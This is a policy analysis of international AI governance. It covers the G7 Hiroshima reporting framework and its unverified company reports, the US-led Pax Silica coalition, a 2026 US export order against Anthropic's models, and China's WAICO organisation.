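Other states can support the process through its Friends Group. Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, launched the group on 2 May 2024 with 49 supporters, according to *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. CAIDP counted 66 countries and regions in the group in March 2026. All of them joined after the G7 had written the principles and the code. A separate Partners' Community of 38 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the World Bank, helps promote the process.

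In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, G7 ministers asked the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, to find ways to monitor how companies applied the code. The OECD wrote a questionnaire, tested it that summer on 20 organisations in 10 countries, and in February 2025 opened it to all eligible organisations.

### One company's report

Anthropic was among the first to file. It was eligible because OECD rules admit organisations from OECD member countries, from members of the Global Partnership on AI (an affiliated group of governments), and from countries that adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI.

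Each company had to answer 39 questions in seven sections, which *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. The questions cover how a company tests for risks, how it protects its systems, who is responsible when something goes wrong, how it tells users that content comes from AI, and what safety research it pays for. Answers can be any length and can link to other documents. Anthropic's report was 10 pages long, Google's 28, OpenAI's 30 and Microsoft's 60.

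Anthropic also had to attest that its answers were accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD's staff then had to check that the company was in an eligible country, that it had answered every question, and that its links worked. They can ask for further information in private. But according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", so nobody in this procedure checks whether Anthropic does what its report describes.

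The OECD published Anthropic's report in full and dated it 15 April 2025. Filing the report entitled Anthropic to have its name and logo appear on the OECD's website under the "HAIP Brand". Under the rules, a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

A company must file again within 12 months. Anthropic's second report appeared on 2 October 2026, almost 18 months after the first and on the same day as 30 others. The OECD lists it under the second quarter of 2026, so Anthropic may have submitted it months before it appeared, while the OECD was revising the questionnaire.

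### Who has filed

By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports from more than 40 organisations.

| Country | Reports published in 2025 | Reports published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| Britain | 0 | 0 |
| Italy | 0 | 0 |
| Outside the G7 | 5 | 5 |

France went from none to ten in the year it held the G7 presidency, which suggests that companies file when their own government encourages them. But encouragement is not always enough. In May 2026 more than 50 organisations, many of them French, pledged to complete the revised questionnaire, according to OECD (2026). Six months later only about 20 of them had a new report on the OECD's list.

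Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have filed reports. Meta and xAI, which also train frontier models, have not, and neither has Mistral, France's leading developer, although it was among those that pledged. China's developers cannot take part because China meets none of the eligibility conditions. Bogen and colleagues found that the same conditions excluded organisations from 13 Friends Group countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, although the status of three of the 13, all EU members, was unclear. The OECD has published reports from a South Korean preparatory school and the Paris public transport operator, organisations that have little to tell governments about frontier AI.

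### What the reports contain

The OECD (2025) analysed the first 20 reports and found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, such as adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. This is encouraging, but the organisations reported the evidence themselves.

Bogen and colleagues, most of them at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, read 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed practitioners. They found most answers too general to verify. Organisations described their testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly separate measures they had introduced from measures they were planning. This was partly because many items on the questionnaire covered whether an organisation did something but not how.

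The reports are also hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten described both these and particular models, and one focused on its models. Some of the developers under the closest public scrutiny gave less detail than they could have and linked to their own policy documents, which they can edit later. This criticism is unlikely to come from hostility to the companies, since Brookings receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which have all filed reports.

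Bogen and colleagues report that answering the questions still helps an organisation's staff find gaps and settle who is responsible for what. Scoring or ranking the reports would make them more useful to outsiders, but researchers at the University of Tokyo met objections to this proposal when they interviewed 11 participating organisations. Companies with weaker practices than their rivals have a reason to object, because scores or rankings would expose the difference.

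A wider survey of corporate disclosure suggests which risks companies leave out when they choose what to report. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among the developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The sample excluded Anthropic and OpenAI, which often write about misalignment, because they were not listed companies. The Hiroshima questionnaire does little to correct the omission at other companies because, as Saeri and colleagues point out, a company can complete even the revised version without naming the risks it faces.

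### The revision of 2026

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework in Paris on 28 May 2026. It has different questions for organisations that develop models, build applications on them, or only use them. It also covers AI agents and is simpler for small businesses to complete. These changes address a valid complaint about the first round, in which a consultancy had to answer the same questions about training models as OpenAI did.

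The revision does not deal with verification. The OECD still publishes reports without reviewing or screening them, and each organisation is responsible for the accuracy of its own. The revision aims mainly to attract more small and medium-sized businesses. That may spread good habits, but a candid report from xAI would be more useful for managing frontier AI than reports from many small firms.

The G7's digital ministers met in Paris the next day. In their declaration, G7 (2026), they commended the revised framework and welcomed the Friends Group's action plan of March 2026. They also promised talks with the OECD and members of the international network of AI testing institutes on making different methods of assessing AI risks comparable. Those talks could matter more than the questionnaire, because some of the institutes have examined frontier models themselves, but the ministers committed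 only to starting them.

### What the Evian summit decided

The G7's leaders met at Evian-les-Bains in France from 15 to 17 June 2026, days after the US government had restricted access to Anthropic's most advanced models. According to unnamed sources cited in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026), the leaders discussed a scheme to let a limited number of "trusted partners" outside the United States use such models to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks. The partners could be countries or companies.

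The summit did not adopt the scheme. The leaders' main text on frontier AI is a passage in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), which mentions neither trusted partners nor the Hiroshima process. In it, the leaders ask finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's opportunities and risks with financial supervisors and technology companies, and ask the G7's group of cybersecurity experts to share more information "as appropriate". *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) quotes a further agreement on sharing data and on common standards for assessing AI models. That agreement presumably comes from another of the summit's nine statements, and neither text gave any country access to a model.

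French President Emmanuel Macron told reporters that he expected progress on access within weeks. He argued that wider access was in Washington's interest because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. The other members were also looking for alternatives. The leaders' working session on AI included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as the chief executives of AI companies from every G7 country and one from India. Bitter takes the guest list as a sign that the other members consider dependence on the United States a liability.

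### Disagreement among allies

The G7's members share many values, and they agreed quickly on AI in 2023. They have since had much more trouble agreeing on questions that affect their industries or security, which suggests that shared values are not enough for agreement.

Governments celebrated the launch of the reporting framework at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but France, the host, could not persuade the United States to sign the summit's joint declaration, according to AFP's *Digital G7 discusses online child protection* (2026). Britain did not sign either, so two G7 members stayed out of a declaration that China signed.

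Energy divided the digital ministers in May 2026. After months of negotiation they made progress on protecting children online but "only nodded to AI's energy impact", according to Dawn's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026). Their declaration notes France's work on using resources efficiently, but welcomes or commends many other initiatives. The copy published by the G7 Research Group in Toronto has two stray closing brackets in its paragraph on energy, probably left over from a draft, since diplomats put disputed wording in square brackets.

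The restriction on Anthropic's models did more damage, because the United States applied a security measure to its closest allies. They would have used the models for defence, but sharing the United States' values and its fear of cyberattacks did not guarantee them access.

The Friends Group includes Vietnam and Laos, which are one-party communist states, and the monarchies of Brunei and the United Arab Emirates. These governments endorsed principles that the G7 based on democracy and human rights, probably because endorsement required so little of them. How much a promise requires of states seems to predict their agreement better than their values do.

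Defenders of shared values could reply that the Trump administration no longer holds the values of the G7 governments that met in Hiroshima. This is partly true, since the American government that helped write the code had left office before the disputes of 2025 and 2026. But values that an election can remove are a poor foundation for a club that has to outlast one government. Shared values may still support less visible cooperation, such as the joint testing by the American and British institutes.

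### What membership is worth

The Hiroshima process has rules but offers few club goods, or benefits reserved for members. A company that files a report has its logo shown on a website. The reports are public, so a developer in China can learn as much from them as one in Japan, and any company can use the questionnaire to examine its own practices without submitting the answers. A state that joins the Friends Group can attend its meetings but gets no chips, models or market access.

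A company also risks little by breaking the rules, and a state that ignores the process altogether loses nothing. The OECD may remove a company from the HAIP Brand page if it is based in an ineligible country, files late, ignores a request for more information, or turns out to have reported inaccurately or acted against its report. The OECD does not check the reports itself, so it would have to learn from someone else that a report was inaccurate or that a company had acted against it. By the end of November 2026, at least nine of the organisations that filed in 2025, including Amazon and SoftBank, had gone more than a year without a new report, and the OECD still displayed their old ones.

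The trusted-partners scheme discussed at Evian, by contrast, would offer a valuable club good, but the leaders announced no rules that partners would have to follow. If access depended on following the code and allowing the reports to be verified, the two arrangements together would resemble O'Keefe's club. However, Washington would still control the benefit, and the other six members could not stop it from changing the conditions.

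Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments count a good report in a company's favour when awarding contracts, a smaller benefit that any government could offer by itself. This would give Meta and xAI a reason to file, but it would also reward polished writing unless somebody checked the answers.

The best argument for the process is that it prepares for binding law. It has given companies and officials in dozens of countries a common vocabulary for risk management, and with very little work, since a report can be as short as nine pages. Saeri and colleagues describe a similar effort on climate change. Companies first disclosed their emissions voluntarily and inconsistently, a task force published a common format in 2017, and regulators later built it into compulsory standards. When Britain required listed companies to report emissions in their annual reports, those companies cut their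 emissions by about 8% relative to European peers.

Those cuts followed a legal duty, however, and the Hiroshima process has not created one. Inside Privacy's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* notes that the code resembles the EU's AI Act and some American state laws because the OECD's earlier AI principles influenced all of them. So far the laws seem to have influenced the reports more than the reverse. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, found that companies emphasised EU legislation as a source of their practices. CAIDP welcomed the first reports in 2025 but urged the G7 to turn the principles into enforceable law, arguing that voluntary commitments could not protect people's rights.

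China's absence is a more serious weakness for a treaty on frontier training than for a questionnaire. Other governments could rely on little of what DeepSeek or Alibaba reported without verification. But even a stricter code would not bind Chinese developers, and American companies can cite competition from them to argue against stricter rules at home.

The Hiroshima process also depends heavily on which country holds the G7 presidency. Japan began the process, Italy commissioned the reporting framework, and France oversaw its revision. The United States, whose president dislikes universal rules, takes over in 2027.

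## US-led coalitions and the charge of hegemony

The United States already has its own AI coalition as it takes over the G7 presidency. Pax Silica, which it founded in December 2025, promises members access to American AI technology, a kind of benefit the Hiroshima process lacks. American authors had recommended a technology coalition of democracies for five years before that, but Pax Silica also includes monarchies and an authoritarian republic.

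### From techno-democracies to an entente

Jared Cohen, then an executive at Google, and Richard Fontaine, the head of CNAS, made the early case for a coalition of democracies in *Uniting the Techno-Democracies* (*Foreign Affairs*, late 2020). They argued that China and other autocracies were shaping the rules for new technology while democracies acted separately. They proposed a "T-12" of the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. The group would begin as an informal forum and later work on common standards and safer supply chains.

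Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set a much more ambitious goal in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). Under his "entente strategy", democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. They would use their lead to gain military superiority and offer AI's benefits to countries that supported them. Eventually, even their adversaries would do better to accept the offer than to compete.

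In June 2026, Amodei restated the plan in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and added duties for members. They would coordinate rules on testing frontier models, under which governments could block the release of dangerous ones, and would have to reject the use of AI for repression. They would also share chips freely among themselves and cooperate on defence. Less democratic countries could join later if they met the standards. Amodei thinks the stakes justify this because a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

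He has an obvious commercial interest in a plan that would deny chips to his Chinese competitors. These proposals also come from a small circle of people, and the 2026 essay thanks Fontaine for his comments.

### Whether a lead makes anyone safer

The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, attacked the entente in *The Hopium Wars* (October 2024). He argues that it assumes the winner will be able to control AI far more capable than people, which nobody yet knows how to do. He calls the race to build such AI a "suicide race" because, unlike in an ordinary arms race, everyone loses as soon as anyone finishes. In his view, a coalition that scales up quickly only brings the disaster closer. He proposes that the United States and China each impose binding safety standards on their own companies. Neither would need to trust the other at first, because neither wants to lose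 control of its own AI.

Supporters of a coalition reply that a lead gives it more time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a closer race puts more pressure on democracies to neglect safety, and they say they want to shift relative progress without speeding up AI overall. But a lead helps only if whoever holds it is willing to give up some of it by slowing down, and Amodei's 2024 plan gave little reason to expect that. His 2026 plan partly answers Tegmark by letting governments block a model's release, but a developer can lose control of a model earlier, during testing, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

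Tegmark's alternative also has a weakness, because it works only if both governments believe they cannot control such a system. If one thinks its engineers have solved the problem, self-interest will lead it to continue.

Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects instead that the coalition Amodei proposes would leave out too many countries to manage the dangers he describes. A pathogen designed with a frontier model would kill people whether or not their governments were members. Inspectors therefore need to see what happens in countries the coalition does not trust, and those countries are unlikely to cooperate under rules they did not help write. Ryan points out that developing countries appear in Amodei's essay only as recipients of benefits, though many have weak hospitals and poor cyber defences. Ryan wants the United Nations General Assembly to start work on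 verification before the next major leap in capability, and would give a body broader than any one coalition the power to restrict the most dangerous systems.

Ryan's model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspections that support it, which were designed for rivals as well as friends. The treaty is less equal than he suggests, since it lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other member, which shows that broad membership can coexist with a privileged group. He is more persuasive about access to information, because a coalition of democracies has no inspectors in China and no obvious way to get them there.

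### The Compute Coalition

Phillips-Robins and colleagues published their case four days before the American government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. They modelled the costs and revenues of a 100-megawatt data centre over 12 years in each of ten countries. In the United States, it would be worth about $10 billion over its life. They then changed one assumption at a time.

| Change to the American data centre | Value lost |
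|---|---|
| It opens a year late | $550 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| The state withdraws its tax incentives | $338 million |
| It opens three months late | $178 million |
| A 20% tariff on servers, with 60% passed on to buyers | $172 million |

Delay is so expensive because the centre would earn nearly $200 million a month when it first ran at full capacity, so the country ranking depends mostly on how fast each country builds. From approval to first operation, a project takes about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The Emirates rank first and the United States second, with a difference in value of 3.5%, or roughly $350 million. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

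These rankings are uncertain. The building times are subjective estimates drawn from a limited number of projects, and the model assumes that a centre earns the same revenue everywhere. A 5% rise in revenue adds about 8.5% to a centre's value, so a modest difference in local demand could cancel the Emirates' advantage. A war could also cancel it. Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates in March 2026, and in the model a long conflict would put the country sixth, 7.8% behind the United States. A 100-megawatt centre is also too small for frontier training, so the results are more relevant to where companies will run AI than to where they will train the most capable systems.

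The political argument is that the United States cannot build everything at home. Its power grid is short of capacity, local opposition to data centres is growing, and in 2023 China generated about 9,500 terawatt-hours of electricity against America's 4,300. Together, the United States, its main allies and India would generate well over what China does. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want these democracies to form a loose network, with no formal organisation and no need to agree on every question of AI policy. They warn against relying too much on the Gulf states, which have close ties to China and want to use AI for surveillance. Yet their model ranks a Gulf monarchy as the best place to build, and a company choosing a data-centre site has no commercial reason to prefer a democracy.

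### Pax Silica

Pax Silica began on 12 December 2025 with seven signatories: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Two Gulf states, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, were the eighth and ninth to join (Hudson Institute, 2026). Nine more parties signed at a summit in Washington in June 2026 (Jewish Insider, *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration*, 2026). They included the European Union, for which the Commission signed on 25 June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). France had at first opposed this, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), which counted 24 signatories in September. But ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) had counted 25 in August.

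In June, The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* named 21 of the members. They included ten of Cohen and Fontaine's twelve techno-democracies. The other two were Canada and France, although France is covered through the EU. The list also included the monarchies of Qatar and the Emirates, and Kazakhstan, an authoritarian republic. Taiwan was not on it, despite its importance to chipmaking, but had attended the launch as a guest, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. Washington appears to have chosen members for their willingness to work with it and for what they can supply, such as minerals, energy, capital or manufacturing.

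The *Pax Silica Declaration* (2025), published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is general. Its signatories affirm a shared commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security, and recognise that they need a reliable supply chain. The State Department's launch statement, quoted in The Tribune, adds the aims of reducing "coercive dependencies" and protecting the materials and capabilities on which AI depends. It also denies that the initiative is meant to isolate anyone.

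The main benefit offered to trusted partners is access to every layer of American AI technology, from chips to models. The Carnegie Endowment noted in March 2026 that Washington had not yet attached licensing requirements to this access. It called the approach a complete reversal of the Biden administration's diffusion rule, which ranked countries in tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. Members will also get smaller advantages, such as Pax Pass, a scheme to speed up checks on AI-related goods they ship through Panama.

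Pax Silica is still not a safety club. It mainly asks its members to cooperate on supply, whereas Amodei's coalition would require its members to test models and renounce AI-powered repression. Alongside Pax Silica, 35 countries have signed an American "AI Opportunity Statement". Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, said the statement's central idea was that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

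Pax Silica may also bar its signatories from joining rival initiatives. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries, which Brookings describes. The draft says that signing the Pax Silica declaration is a commitment, and that a signatory cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target is a new Chinese-led organisation that Kazakhstan has joined, but the draft does not name China. Its wording could also cover a project by Europe, Japan and South Korea to build their own AI capacity. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send the letter, so the draft is evidence of what some officials want but not yet of a rule.

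### The charge of hegemony

The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* observes that the name Pax Silica recalls the Pax Romana. Rome imposed that peace, and critics suspect that a US-led coalition would work in a similar way. They reason that one member controls something the others need and can take it away without asking them. Knowing this, the others avoid displeasing that member, even on matters the coalition's rules do not cover. In the critics' view, that member therefore governs the rest, even if the founding document describes a partnership.

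Suppose the Dutch tax authority comes to depend on an American AI model, and the US government wants the Dutch company ASML to stop servicing its chipmaking machines in China. Dutch ministers may give way on ASML because they fear losing access to the model, even if American officials never mention it.

The argument is stronger for models than for chips, because no country can make advanced chips alone. Brookings lists what the United States needs from others, including European lithography systems and optics, Japanese materials and South Korean memory. This dependence gives the allies some protection, but Washington claims authority under American law over some equipment made abroad with American technology.

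Hosting data centres is of limited help to the allies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a government can tax, inspect and regulate a data centre on its territory, but that this does not give it control of the models running there. A model that no longer receives updates from its developer soon falls behind.

Allies could also fall back on open-weight models from Chinese developers, some of which are not far behind the frontier. These may be good enough for many public services, but they would poorly serve a cyber defender who needs a model at least as good as the attacker's.

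### The order of 12 June 2026

An American order to Anthropic soon gave the critics a real example. On 12 June, the company received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. Anthropic would need a licence before providing either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, wherever that person was, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, which carried a report by Bloomberg News based on a copy of the letter. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. An American official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

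The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic, which was defending its own product, said it had seen the technique find only a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) cites a single source for another explanation, that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with it.

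Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown published on Mondaq. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the Commerce Department require a licence where goods or technology might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The firm found no precedent for using these provisions to require a licence for every foreign person.

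They also questioned whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. The department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority.

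The government retreated in two stages. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure got the model back first. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases for future ones, and report malicious activity. Foreign users could use Fable 5 again from 1 July. Overseas partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5, according to International Business Times UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*.

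The 18 days confirmed that the United States can withdraw a club good on its own. The order made no exception for allies or for members of Pax Silica. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the previous weeks, but British users lost access along with everyone else. When Washington began to ease the order, it put American organisations first.

It is harder to show that the United States used this power to govern other states. The order targeted a company, it cut off Americans too, and Anthropic made the concessions that ended it. Washington is not known to have asked any ally for anything. Helberg told the June summit that the government was being careful with its most advanced models to protect friends and partners from attack. If the danger was as serious as officials apparently believed, a short interruption may also have served the allies. But they could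 not judge this, because the letter gave no reasons and nobody publicly consulted them.

The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June, while the order was still in force. On a charitable reading, the Commission saw the shutdown as a brief mistake. Brookings explains such decisions differently, arguing that middle powers side with Washington by default because they have built nothing of their own to complement it. Asked about Anthropic that week, a State Department representative told The National that "ensuring American technology dominance" was compatible with protecting critical technologies, and that Pax Silica was built on that understanding.

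### How a leader could bind itself

A powerful state can sometimes make its leadership acceptable by accepting limits on its power. The political scientist John Ikenberry argued in *After Victory* (2001) that the winners of great wars have done this through institutions. They give up some freedom to exploit their advantage now, and in exchange weaker states accept an order that will still favour the winners after their advantage has shrunk. The United States has a similar reason to accept limits on AI, since its lead over China may not last and its partners are already looking for alternatives.

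Several authors have suggested parts of such a bargain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that tiered access to chips would last longer if Washington negotiated it with allies in return for shared standards on matters such as data centre security. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the process to be transparent, set out in statute and based on technical facts. Hoefer contrasts policy made by private letter with rules that a government publishes in draft for comment by those affected. Mayer Brown's lawyers note that the Commerce Department could publish a technical definition of the models that concern it, so that developers and foreign customers would at least know which models those are.

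Combined, and with some details added, these rules might have members agree in advance which capabilities justify an emergency suspension, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without human help. A government that ordered a suspension would have to give the other members its reasons within a day. The order would expire after a week unless a panel of members upheld it. Vetted defenders of hospitals, banks and power grids would keep their access, on the same terms in every member country.

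Under these rules, Lutnick could still have acted on 12 June. He would have had to explain the order by the 13th, and it would have lapsed on the 19th if the panel found that other public models could do the same. If he had shown that Chinese intelligence officers were using Mythos, the panel could have extended the suspension and perhaps narrowed it to the accounts involved. But that evidence might be secret, and Washington shares its most sensitive intelligence with very few countries. It could agree on such a panel much more easily with Britain and Australia than with Kazakhstan.

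The rules should allow access to be withdrawn, since a club needs that threat against members who cheat. The arrangement is hegemonic because one member alone decides when to withdraw access, so the remedy is to share that decision.

A promise from the president would not be enough, since the Commerce Department's three advisory opinions were still on its website when Lutnick's letter contradicted them. A statute would be harder to set aside, particularly if it narrowed the two provisions Lutnick used and let foreign customers challenge an order in American courts. But the United States has a record of insisting that it alone can judge its security. When World Trade Organization panels ruled in December 2022 that US steel tariffs were not justified on security grounds, the United States rejected their authority to decide the question.

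Allies may therefore need leverage of their own to make American promises credible. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could give a country or bloc real influence, if it could credibly threaten to take that compute offline. The EU has such a share, though using it this way would also hurt European customers. The allies' position in chipmaking is much stronger. Brookings advises them not to use that position to pressure Washington, which could retaliate by restricting advanced chips or tightening cloud contract terms. But it also calls this mutual dependence a reason for restraint on both sides. The allies' position in chipmaking can restrain Washington only if American officials think the allies might one day use it.

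## Chinese-led bodies and competition between two clubs

States without a company like ASML or Samsung have little leverage to restrain Washington, but they can turn to another supplier. China has been preparing an offer for them since 2023. In July 2026 it set up a permanent institution for that offer, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai.

### What China offers

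Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a day after the United States tightened its controls on chip exports. The initiative is a short list of principles that calls on governments to respect one another's sovereignty over AI, test systems according to their risk, and give developing countries a larger say. It also opposes forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI, which is obviously aimed at the American controls.

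In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries train specialists, build infrastructure and use AI. The United States supported it, and no country asked for a vote. The resolution covers only civilian AI and does not require anyone to pay for anything.

A year later, the leaders of BRICS issued a statement on AI in Rio de Janeiro. The group of large emerging economies, which includes China, India, Russia and the United Arab Emirates, wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and defended each country's right to develop AI under its own laws. Brazil chaired the summit, so the statement is better evidence than anything Beijing published alone that these ideas appeal to other governments.

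Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The same day, China released an action plan for open-source cooperation, shared technology and joint research. Beijing presented the organisation as a "useful supplement" to the United Nations in which each member could develop AI to suit its own circumstances, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. Foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

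The most useful part of China's offer is the open-weight models its developers publish, which come close to the frontier and require no international organisation. A hospital in Tanzania can download one, adapt it to Swahili and run it on its own servers, where neither Beijing nor Washington can switch it off.

### WAICO at the end of 2026

The proposal failed to win formal approval in 2025, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement, including Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African states and 12 Asian states. Eight more, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, 38 countries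 had signed. India and the United Arab Emirates, which had endorsed the BRICS statement, were not among the founders.

China has most of the members' computing power. According to Abecassis and colleagues, the other members together have at most 5% of the world's compute.

The agreement creates WAICO, an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The RCC, a body of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems work together, and supporting open-source AI. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, adds that WAICO will help members align their national strategies and run joint research and education projects. Neither the RCC nor Klerk.ru lists any power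 to license developers, inspect data centres or punish a member.

The organisation was still being set up in November. Beijing Daily reported that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. Three days later, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first to ratify and would work to bring the organisation into operation. Klerk.ru says the agreement took effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian government decree accepting the agreement, so the date may apply only to the decree.

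### The terms compared

Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI supply chains, makes a different offer.

| | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Treaty | Non-binding declaration |
| Who can join | Any willing government | Partners that Washington trusts |
| Main benefits | Training, open models, common standards, joint projects | American chips and models, investment projects, faster trade in AI goods |
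| Safety duties | None known, though officials have promised guidelines | None known |
| Sovereignty | Each member develops AI as it sees fit | Members rely less on rivals and more on American technology |
| Joining the other club | No known bar | A draft American letter would rule it out |

The Chinese treaty appears to require less of its members than the American declaration would if the State Department sent that letter. China's respect for sovereignty attracts governments that resent foreign conditions, but it would also make a later safety agreement harder to enforce. Members that joined on the understanding that each may develop AI as it sees fit could reasonably refuse inspectors. The principle also does not free them from dependence, since a ministry that runs on Huawei equipment needs Huawei to maintain it.

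### How a second club changes the bargain

A state that can choose between two clubs can use each club's offer to bargain for better terms from the other. Suppose a state values an American club's benefits at 6 and the burden of its safety rules at 4, for a net gain of 2. A Chinese club offers benefits worth 3 and has no rules. The state prefers the Chinese club unless Washington raises its benefits above 7 or reduces the burden of its rules below 3.

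Washington will be tempted to relax its rules rather than offer more chips. Extra chips for one state leave fewer for others, whereas weaker rules have no immediate downside for the United States, and the whole world shares the added danger. China can respond with another benefit, and Washington can relax its rules again. This continues until Washington has no rules left to give up, or decides that a state without them would endanger the United States itself.

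The example assumes that the state has to choose. If it could join both clubs, it would gain 2 from one and 3 from the other, as long as the benefits of one didn't replace those of the other. China's offer would then give it no reason to turn down the American one. Under a ban on double membership, joining the American club would mean giving up everything the state gets from the Chinese club. The State Department's draft could therefore make WAICO a more serious competitor than it is now.

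China's open-weight models give every state a better fallback if it stays out of a club, and Brookings notes that they cost so little to obtain that they weaken the commercial case for building an alternative. But they give China little power over the states that use them. That may change, because China has been considering limits on foreign access to some of its advanced models, according to Outlook Business' *China Or US?*, which draws on Reuters. If Beijing then reserved its best models for WAICO members, it would have a benefit it could withhold, and it could attach conditions to access, including safety rules.

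### States that deal with both

Kazakhstan is the clearest test, because in August 2026 it was the only country known to have joined both clubs. It joined Pax Silica on 25 June, and its government expected investment, technology transfer, AI infrastructure and high-tech manufacturing, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. Three weeks later it signed the WAICO agreement. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev travelled to Shanghai and praised China's leadership, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

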